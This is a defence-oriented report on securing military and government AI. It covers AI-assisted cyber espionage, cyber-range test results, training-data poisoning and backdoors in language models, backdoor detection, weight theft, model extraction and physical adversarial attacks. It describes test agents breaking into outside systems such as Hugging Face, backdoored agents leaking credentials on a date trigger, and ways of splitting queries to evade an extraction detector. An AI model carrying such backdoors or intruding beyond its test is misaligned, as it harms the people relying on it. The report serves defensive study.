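In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had used its Claude model as an agent, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to enter about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100. The attackers had used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do, but an AI agent had linked the stages of their attack. Anthropic expects scaffolding, the software that attackers build around a model, to become a better guide to how dangerous they are than the individual tasks they give the model.

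Midnight Blizzard also used Claude. From December 2025 to August 2026, the group attacked more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and other European countries, according to Kravchenko's *Anthropic exposed Russian cyberspies who used its AI to attack Ukraine*. The model helped at almost every stage, from finding targets to removing hundreds of gigabytes of data. When security software detected a malicious program, the AI worked out why and rewrote the program until the software no longer detected it. Skilled programmers could already do this by hand, but automation makes each detection a smaller setback for the attacker.

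European officials describe a similar gain in speed. Dutch military intelligence reported that Russia had partly automated its cyberattacks, so work that once took hours now takes seconds, according to LB.ua's *Розвідка Нідерландів* (2026). Ukraine's cyber response team saw signs of AI in phishing emails, fake websites and malicious code more often between January and September 2026 than the year before, Censor.NET reported in *Russia has stepped up cyberattacks on Ukrainian government institutions and businesses*. These accounts mostly describe faster versions of known methods and give few figures.

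The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a human expert would need for each cyber task, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every 8 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

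AISI also has models carry out full attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But the networks were small and undefended, and the models started inside them.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The builders hardened the network and did not plant a route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)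 reports just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and one standard Windows protection was disabled. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better scaffolding, more computing power or human guidance could have improved them. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

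Some intrusions in 2026 had no hostile sponsor. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Developers' agents also entered other outside systems, including Australia's Medicare portal. A defender who considers only enemies that want to attack a system would miss this kind of intruder, which may come from a badly contained test elsewhere.

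### Whether criminals gain the abilities of states

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warns that AI lets less skilled attackers do work that used to require specialists. Those attackers could include amateurs. In the Zero Energy figures, a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, which is within the budget and time of OC1, RAND's class for amateurs.

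However, criminals can't simply buy what AISI tested, because OpenAI controls access to its models and can add safeguards, monitor use and ban customers. Criminals would have to get around those controls, steal the weights or wait for a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

Attackers may not have to wait long for open-weight models to match today's best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between the two at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on cyber ranges. If the length of tasks that the best closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model that trails by 4 to 7 months can handle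 tasks roughly 36% to 55% as long.

Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus $85 for the closed models used for comparison. Safeguards barely hindered the tests.

The gap could widen again. AISI notes that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the latest frontier models. Even so, Kimi K3 completed one of ten full simulated attacks and helped with offensive work without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

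The main contrary evidence comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

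The trial measured what people achieved, so it is a useful check on claims based only on automated tests. But it ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, before the largest jumps that AISI recorded. The models also refused some requests from half of the participants with AI, and an open-weight model might not have refused. The trial therefore shows that access to a good model did not turn novices into capable attackers in 2025, but not what a criminal could do with an agent that runs most of the attack itself.

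State attackers also have advantages that even an excellent AI agent can't give a criminal, such as spies inside a ministry, legal power over a supplier and an army that can capture a drone. Sulmeyer (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that even states have rarely achieved broad, lasting effects with cyber weapons. They have struggled to predict the effects, work around their own classification rules and assemble enough experts. AI could ease the shortage of experts for both criminals and states, but an extortionist usually doesn't need a broad, lasting effect.

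AI is most likely giving criminals some of the technical skill that once required a large team, but not a state's other resources. RAND's classes still apply, because they describe operations comparable to the work of a given number of people, however many people actually take part. One person with good AI agents might now mount an OC3 operation, so a defender should not rule out an OC3 attack just because the likely attackers are few or poor.

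### Known attacks on military AI

Very few attacks on military AI are public. The clearest is part of Midnight Blizzard's campaign. Kravchenko reports that the hackers stole the software for a drone's machine-vision system and spent several days analysing it to reconstruct the design, parts list and suppliers. TechCentral.ie's *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* describes the stolen material as email archives and development tools for drone software, and adds that the hackers learned about unreleased products.

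Both accounts rely on Anthropic's report. Neither mentions model weights or gives any sign that Russia used the software to deceive a drone. Ukraine could reasonably prepare for that possibility, but it is an inference from the theft.

In other recent cases, hackers used AI to attack governments, but the reports don't describe attacks on AI models. Canada's prime minister disclosed on 1 December 2026 that hackers with AI tools had breached government networks, including those of the defence and foreign ministries. Sources told the broadcaster CBC that the hackers took at least 125,000 files from the export-control system, according to Head Topics' *Canadian Government Breached by AI-Enabled Hackers in Major Data Theft*. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the European Commission and a British government department.

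There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy poisoning the training data of a deployed military model, or using planted text to take over a military AI agent. Such attacks may be rare or secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The drone theft became known because the hackers used Claude, which let Anthropic see what they were doing. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the theft might have stayed unknown.

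For now, defenders have to estimate these risks from civilian incidents, laboratory tests and what they know of an enemy's methods. A risk assessment should label such estimates as inference so that readers don't mistake a plausible attack for one that has already happened.

### Matching attackers to three systems

The four questions give quite different answers for an unclassified assistant, a classified planning tool and a drone's target recogniser.

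| | Unclassified assistant | Classified planning tool | Drone's target recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attackers | Criminals and foreign intelligence services | Foreign intelligence services and insiders | Enemy forces and intelligence services |
| What they want | Logins, files to sell, a picture of the force's weaknesses | War plans, or worse advice in a crisis | To hide targets, misdirect the drone or copy its design |
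| What they can reach | Web pages, emails, staff and their accounts | Suppliers, staff and files carried onto the network | The scene in front of the camera, captured drones, the maker's network |
| What they can spend | OC1 to OC4 | OC4, possibly OC5, and insiders with almost no money | Very little for a decoy, up to OC4 or more against the maker |
| How long they can wait | Weeks for criminals, years for spies | Years | Days in battle, years for design work |

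The unclassified assistant faces the widest range of attackers because it comes into contact with so many people and outside documents. Criminals are the most likely to attack it, and a defence that stops OC3 operations would block most of them. That defence might not stop a spy who spends two years collecting ordinary maintenance and staffing questions. If the assistant's answers could reveal which units are struggling, the defender should plan for OC4.

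Most criminals cannot reach the classified planning tool, so its defender can worry less about the number of attacks and more about how skilled they are. The people who carry models and files across the air gap matter most, along with their suppliers. An enemy might also prefer to make the tool's plans slightly worse rather than disable it, because planners will switch to another method if they see the system fail but may keep using slightly worse plans. If the tool holds plans for a major war, an OC5 attacker is a realistic assumption.

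RAND's classes work well for the drone's manufacturer but badly for the battlefield. Midnight Blizzard's theft suggests that makers of drone software should plan for at least OC4. At the front, a soldier with a painted sheet has a tiny budget, but his state may have spent millions finding out which pattern to paint. Drones also crash, and one intact wreck may contain the same weights as every other drone of its type. The defender should assume that the enemy will eventually have a copy of the model and can test decoys on it for months, so the recogniser has to remain useful after the enemy has its weights.

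## Protecting training data, model files and weights

Many people handle a model before it reaches a drone or a depot. Someone collects the training data and someone labels it. A developer trains the model, and a second team may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The agency then downloads the file, loads it with software from other suppliers, updates it, stores it and eventually deletes it. An attacker may be able to change or copy the model at any of these stages, so each needs its own check.

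### Training data and labels

Data poisoning works because training adjusts the weights to fit whatever examples the model receives. Smith and Ingram describe a well-known experiment in which researchers added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data, labelled as speed limit signs. The model learned to connect the square with the wrong label. A model with this kind of backdoor still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so a normal accuracy test won't reveal the problem.

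People who label data can plant a backdoor too. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2023 in which researchers did this by changing only the labels on pictures. This matters for defence because labelling is slow and expensive, and many organisations buy labelled data or use public collections.

The first step is to record where the data came from. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published by the US National Security Agency and its partners in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, recommends keeping a catalogue of trusted data sources. It also suggests writing security conditions into contracts with outside data suppliers. To protect labels, a defender can have two people independently label the same random sample, and log every later change. Sampling will find careless or widespread errors but may miss a small number of planted examples.

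### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. In one earlier study, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens of planted text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, at about 20 tokens per weight, and the team also trained the two smallest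 sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

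The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set had roughly 155 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

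Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But a fine-tuning set is often small enough for people to read in full. If the depot fine-tunes its agent on 1,000 past orders, two clerks could check all of them in a few days.

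Souly and colleagues showed that a bigger training set is not a defence in itself, but their results don't mean that 250 web pages are enough to take over a military model. They put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool might need more examples. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

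### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Most agencies receive a model after someone else has trained it, so they can't rely on checking the data. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether a defender can detect a backdoor by examining the finished model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main methods:

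- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models for comparison.
- Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find the trigger. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as the models grew.

Detectors often did well on the kind of model they were built for and worse on others. In one round, four teams' detectors separated poisoned language models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tested those detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference to detector performance.

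A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. A trigger that works only 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, false shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to identify the cow. Detectors sometimes flagged clean models because of these shortcuts. Such alarms still have some use, since an enemy could exploit the shortcuts too. The programme did not cover AI agents, and it did little work on language models with more than 7 billion weights.

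Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce some of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model. It doesn't have to find the trigger's exact wording, because variations often activate the backdoor too.

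According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, that result is statistically consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. If the true rate were 5% and one model in 1,000 were poisoned, an agency that scanned 1,000 models would get about 50 false alarms and probably one real one, and it would need analysts to investigate each alarm.

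*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that calculate a likely trigger never found the real one. Trying candidate words one by one found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates and knew where in the prompt to put it. A real defender would have neither advantage. If the trigger were a pair of words from a list of that size, the defender would have about 576 million pairs to try.

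Some backdoors are triggered by ordinary details, such as a person or a date, rather than an unusual phrase. One group of models in *ToxScreen* became hostile whenever a particular person was mentioned. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that leaks credentials through an extra tool call when the system date is in 2026, while giving the user the same answer as before. A buyer who tested that agent in 2025 and read only its answers would have found nothing wrong. The proposed defence checks what the agent does while it runs, without needing access to the weights or training data.

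A partial result can still help an analyst. When a test model's trigger was based on the word "deployment", the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked similar phrases first, although none set off the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoned models often became easier to manipulate in general, which could also be a warning sign.

Detection also has theoretical limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) recounts a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test can find, even with full access to the weights. The proof covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, so it does not apply to commercial models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends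 the idea to deeper networks and to testers with unlimited computing power.

Such proofs depend on what the tester can compare the model with. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that one proof for trained image classifiers compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise added, not with the original. A defender with a trusted copy of the original could compare the two files directly. Undetectable backdoors are therefore most worrying when the attacker is the developer or its training contractor, because then no trusted original exists.

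Removing a backdoor is also difficult, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damage to the model an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that some specialised training reduces the risk even when the defender doesn't know the trigger, but that ordinary safety training is unreliable. If an agency finds a backdoor and has another suitable model, replacing the compromised model is safer than repairing it. A clean scan is useful, but it is not enough reason to accept a model of unknown origin.

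### Downloaded files, libraries and updates

A model file can run malicious code on a computer even if the model itself works correctly. According to Smith and Ingram, the malicious models on Hugging Face exploited Pickle, a common model format that lets a file run code. Formats such as safetensors remove this particular danger by storing the weights without executable code.

NSA advises organisations to load a new model in an isolated area and scan it for malicious code before running it on their main network. The isolated machine should have no real data or passwords, so that a malicious file has nothing to steal. Staff can also watch whether the file tries to open a connection. Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they will not find a backdoor in the weights.

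Staff also need to know that they have the right file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and the buyer can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid.

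A bill of materials helps an agency find every system that uses a faulty library or a suspect dataset, but it can only be as accurate as the supplier's records. If an attacker plants text in a well-known dataset, the dataset keeps its name, so the name alone won't reveal the tampering. The agency should compare the list with what it received and ask about anything missing.

Software libraries need the same care as model files. Smith and Ingram report that mistakes in the automated system that builds TensorFlow, a popular AI library, could have let an attacker publish malicious releases. An agency can keep approved versions of its libraries in an internal store, with their hashes, and block installation from public sites. These measures would have stopped the PyTorch impostor package, because the installation tool would never have looked on the public site. They would not stop a malicious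 official release unless someone examined it before approving it.

When a supplier replaces a model, earlier security test results no longer apply, so NSA recommends a full evaluation before the new version goes into use. It also recommends keeping the last good version so that staff can restore it quickly. But old versions may contain flaws that were later fixed. Keras, another AI library, added a safe mode for loading files, yet a file in an older format could make it use the old, vulnerable code. Staff should therefore keep a list of versions that are safe to restore and block the rest.

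### What a buyer cannot check

The checks available to an agency depend on how it gets the model.

| Arrangement | Check the file | Scan the weights for backdoors | Check the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the agency's computers | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Commercial model installed on the agency's network | Usually, through a hash or signature | Only if the supplier gives access to the weights | Only what the supplier discloses |
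| Commercial model run by the supplier | No | No | Only what the supplier discloses |

Suppliers have good reason to withhold weights, which are their most valuable product, and data, which may include other customers' information or copyrighted material. When they do, the buyer has to trust checks it cannot repeat. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner does not work on models available only through a supplier's interface. NSA's guidance is mainly for organisations that run an outside developer's model themselves, and does not apply to those using a system someone else operates.

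A buyer in that position can still test the model's behaviour, although a backdoor may stay hidden without its trigger. The buyer can also negotiate contract terms such as a fixed model version, notice before any change, a record of data sources, and the right to have an independent team scan the weights at the supplier's site. NSA recommends requiring the developer to provide a threat model, which describes the attacks the developer considered.

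Open-weight models are easier to inspect, but they are not necessarily safer. Attackers can inspect them too, and anyone can publish an altered copy. A large commercial developer may also protect its training process much better than an unknown group on a public site. Being able to examine the weights is an advantage when a system has dangerous privileges, but the supplier's record may matter more for a chatbot with no tools.

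### Storing and deleting weights

Weight theft and model extraction require different defences. Extraction uses a model's answers to build an approximate copy without access to the weight file, so encrypting the file does not prevent it. Limiting the number of queries can hinder extraction, but it does not stop a thief who has reached the server from taking the exact model.

An open-weight model needs protection from tampering but not from theft. If the agency has fine-tuned the model on its own data, the new weights also need protection from theft, because they may reveal some of that data. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model.

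NSA recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys from extraction. It also recommends keeping the weights in a separate, highly restricted part of the network and requiring two people for sensitive access. Because the keys and weights are stored separately, an intruder who reaches only one of them still can't read the model.

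RAND's 2024 report on model weights identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND's five security levels (SL) are numbered to match its attacker classes, and each level builds on those before it. The measures below are typical examples for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
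|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Software patches, strong passwords, ordinary security tools |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Weights kept on servers and encrypted, stronger login checks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few copies, few people with access, screening and monitoring of staff |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Tightly isolated systems, protection of weights during use, strict checks on suppliers |
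| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks, specialised hardware, physical limits on outgoing data |

A physical limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights without blocking its answers, because the weights are much larger. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, an intruder could copy it out in about 39 hours. At one kilobyte per second, copying it would take more than four years, but the connection could still carry a few hundred words of text each second. The limit has to be built into the hardware, because an intruder who controls the server could remove a software limit.

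SL5 is still more of a goal than a working standard. In May 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published the first revision of their SL5 standard for data centres that develop advanced AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, national security, data centres and chip suppliers are contributing to a technical roadmap. Nevo, who led RAND's original report, proposes a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings, and is meant to give the United States the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important.

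The US standards agency, NIST, has also released a draft on AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft analyses threats and security gaps and proposes basic recommendations.

Even perfectly secure storage would not protect everything an AI developer knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal research ideas, and a person can pass on some of these ideas in a short conversation. A defence agency that only runs models has fewer such secrets to protect, but its staff may know which targets its recognition models tend to miss.

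A high security level at one site doesn't protect copies elsewhere. If an agency stores a model at SL4 and installs the same model at 20 bases with SL2 security, a thief will target one of the bases. The agency should either protect every copy to the same level or keep the model at one site and let the bases query it remotely.

Deletion has to cover every copy, including backups and test or compressed versions. NSA recommends permanently deleting models and keys once a process no longer needs them, but it also recommends keeping backups that nobody can alter. Both are possible if the backups are encrypted, because destroying every copy of the key makes the backup unreadable. Before returning rented equipment or closing a cloud account, staff should confirm that the supplier holds no readable copy.

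### Model extraction

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against extraction in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, which they presented at a military communications conference. The researchers work mainly for the defence company Thales. They warn that an enemy could use a copied model to develop and test deceptions without the real system's operators seeing any sign of it.

The simulated target was a small image model that read handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. The attacker could send 2,500 queries. The defence was PRADA, a detector that looks for unnatural statistical patterns in the queries from each client (a separate user or account). PRADA began its analysis only after a client had sent 50 queries.

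| Simulation | Attack queries detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attacking client | 46.2% | 100% |
| 400 attacking clients, each checked separately | 0% | None |
| 400 attacking clients, all checked together | 83.1% | 100% |
| 400 clients checked together, with 99% ordinary-looking queries | 99.3% | 1% |

With 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, so PRADA never had enough data to analyse any of them. A limit on each client restricts an attacker's total queries only if the attacker can't get more clients. The 400 clients could have sent almost 20,000 queries without being analysed if each had stayed just under 50.

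Checking all the clients together solved this problem until the attacker mixed in ordinary-looking queries. The detector then found 99.3% of the attack queries, but only because it flagged nearly everything. About 1% of the alarms were correct, roughly the same as the share of traffic that was hostile, so operators learned nothing useful from an alarm.

A handwritten-digit model is much simpler than a military target recogniser and very different from a large language model. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested only one detector, which dates from 2018. Their results show how such a defence can fail, but not how many queries an attacker would need to copy a military system.

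A military portal that requires an identity card has an advantage over a public website, because an attacker would have to steal or control many real accounts to imitate 400 clients. But a few hundred compromised accounts are harder to notice among more than a million legitimate ones. Allied networks that share an AI service may have weaker identity checks at some of their connections.

The defender can also make each answer less useful to someone copying the model. NSA recommends returning only the information needed for the task. A recogniser might report "truck" without the exact probability of each alternative, though this could make uncertain cases harder for an analyst to judge. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend monitoring what all the queries together could reveal, rather than each client's behaviour. They present this as a direction for research and did not test such a system.

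### Captured devices

Query limits no longer protect a model once an enemy has recovered the drone it runs on, because the enemy can disconnect the drone from the network and query the model as often as the hardware allows. An enemy who can also read the weights can calculate which changes to a vehicle's appearance are most likely to fool the model, then test decoys before using them in battle. A successful decoy may work against every drone that runs the same model.

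An army that flies many drones should expect the enemy to capture one intact. If each flight has a 0.5% chance of leaving an intact drone in enemy hands, the chance of at least one such loss over 500 flights is about 92% (1 − 0.995^500). The defender therefore needs to make the model on a captured drone harder to read and limit how long it stays useful.

Encryption protects the weights on a drone that is switched off, if the key is not stored with them. The crew could load the key just before take-off and keep it only in memory that clears when the power fails. But the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an enemy who captures it while it is running may be able to recover them from memory. Giving each drone its own key stops one stolen key from unlocking the other drones' files, but it doesn't help once the enemy has read the weights, because the other drones use the same ones.

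Tamper resistance makes it harder to open the device or read its chips, for instance with a sensor that erases the key when someone opens the case. Tamper resistance adds cost and weight, and a rough landing might erase a key that the army still needs. A well-equipped laboratory may eventually defeat it, especially with several wrecks to practise on, but a delay of a few months could still be valuable if the model changes in the meantime. NSA recommends related protections for stored weights, such as disabling unneeded hardware connections and guarding against leaks through electrical signals.

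A smaller onboard model gives the enemy less to steal. A drone looking for tanks in one region doesn't need a model that recognises every ship and aircraft, so the army can keep the full version at headquarters. Drones usually need compressed models anyway. However, a smaller model may make more mistakes, and relying on headquarters for difficult cases requires a radio link that the enemy can jam. Shrinking the model also doesn't protect the capabilities that remain on board, which may be the ones the enemy most wants to defeat.

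With rapid replacement, the army assumes the enemy will get the model and replaces it before the enemy can exploit it. If recovering the weights and building a decoy takes eight weeks, replacing the model every six weeks could keep the army ahead. But a new model trained on nearly the same data may make the same mistakes, so a decoy built for the old one might still work. The new version should use different training data or a different design, and the army should test it against decoys that fooled the old one. Each replacement also has to go through the checks on files and updates, so a six-week cycle is impossible if those checks take three months.

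| Measure | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Protects a device that has lost power | The running device needs readable weights |
| Tamper resistance | Delays recovery of the weights | A skilled laboratory may defeat it |
| Smaller onboard model | Reveals fewer abilities | The remaining model can still be studied |
| Rapid replacement | Shortens the useful life of a stolen model | Old decoys may fool the new version |

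Encryption with a removable key is probably the best starting point for most drones, because it is relatively cheap and many wrecks will have lost power. Rapid replacement becomes more important as losses increase, because it is the only one of the four defenses that helps after the enemy has read the weights. An army that cannot replace its model quickly should at least run different models on different drones, so that one captured drone does not expose the whole fleet.

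## Testing image and sensor models against deception

An evasion attack changes only what a sensor picks up, and it can make a drone's working target recogniser miss a real object, mislabel it or report one that isn't there. The attacker doesn't have to poison the model's training data or steal its weights. The same approach can work on models that detect ships in radar returns or identify radio signals.

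### Small changes to an input

Let x be an input such as a photograph, y its correct label and f(x) the model's answer. The attacker adds a change δ whose size may not exceed a limit ε. The attack succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. For pixel values from 0 to 255, researchers often set ε at 8, a change most people would hardly notice.

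Such small changes can work because their effects add up. Suppose a simple model scores an image by multiplying each of 100,000 pixel values by 0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results. The attacker changes every pixel value by 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in whichever direction lowers the score, and the score falls by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01. Real models are more complicated but have a similar weakness.

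For a model that identifies radio signals, δ is an extra transmission and ε limits its power. The attacker has less control over the input than with a stored photograph, because the extra signal reaches the receiver weakened, delayed and mixed with noise.

### Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs that someone has altered to fool it. If w stands for the model's weights and L for the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is, the aim is to

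minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the worst permitted change to one training example. The computer approximates this change by altering the image in several small steps that each raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

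Researchers often measure the result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that include aircraft, ships and trucks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a model that was about 74% accurate under a standard set of attacks with ε at 8, which was then a record. The same model was about 94% accurate on unaltered photographs, compared with more than 99% for the best models without this protection, so its error rate with no attacker present was at least six times as high as theirs.

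The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, concludes that such benchmarks are inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. It also warns that defences trained against known attacks are ineffective against new ones. For instance, a defence trained against small changes across a whole image doesn't cover a sticker that completely changes a few hundred pixels. Some methods can guarantee that no change within one patch of the image will alter the model's answer, but they have usually applied only in restricted cases and reduced accuracy.

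### From the laboratory to the field

An attacker who hangs a printed sheet on a truck to fool a drone has less control over the image than a digital attacker, who can change every pixel. The physical attacker controls only the sheet and has to choose its pattern before knowing where the drone will come from. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from DOD's advanced research agency, lists obstacles to physical attacks, including lighting, weather, glare, movement, distance and viewing angle.

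A printed pattern has to keep working as viewing conditions change, whereas a digital attack has to work on only one image. The camera captures less detail from farther away. If a drone's camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes images 1,920 pixels wide, a two-metre pattern is about 67 pixels wide at 50 metres but only about 7 at 500 metres. The pattern looks narrower from an angle, and a fold in the sheet may hide part of it. Shade and low sun change its colours, which the printer may not have reproduced exactly, and rain or mud can cover it.

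Some physical attacks still work when the camera is moving. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The model classified it as a speed limit sign in all laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car.

An attack that fools a model on most frames may still not fool the system around it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of certain systems, but overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after recognising it, so the attacker has to hide it continuously. If an attack hid a sign in 85% of frames and each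 frame were independent, it would succeed in 20 consecutive frames only about 4% of the time. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real figure would be higher, but the protection is still considerable.

A drone that tracks vehicles from frame to frame should benefit in the same way. But its memory could help an enemy who uses decoys, because a single false sighting might stay on the map.

### Designing a deception test

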